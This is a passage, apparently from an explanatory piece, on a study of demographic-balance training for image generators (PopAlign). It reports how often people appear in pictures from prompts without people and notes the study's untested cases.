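Developers can avoid this during training by using only prompts that leave the choice open, but the training may still have the same effect on other prompts. Onoda and colleagues tested 80 prompts for objects, landscapes and other scenes without people, and found people in 1.6% of the trained generator's pictures and 2.2% of the base model's. They warn that equal shares don't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group, but they did not test such prompts or prompts that name a race or gender. PopAlign lost little accuracy on prompts that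 name both, but a generator trained with a group reward could lose more.
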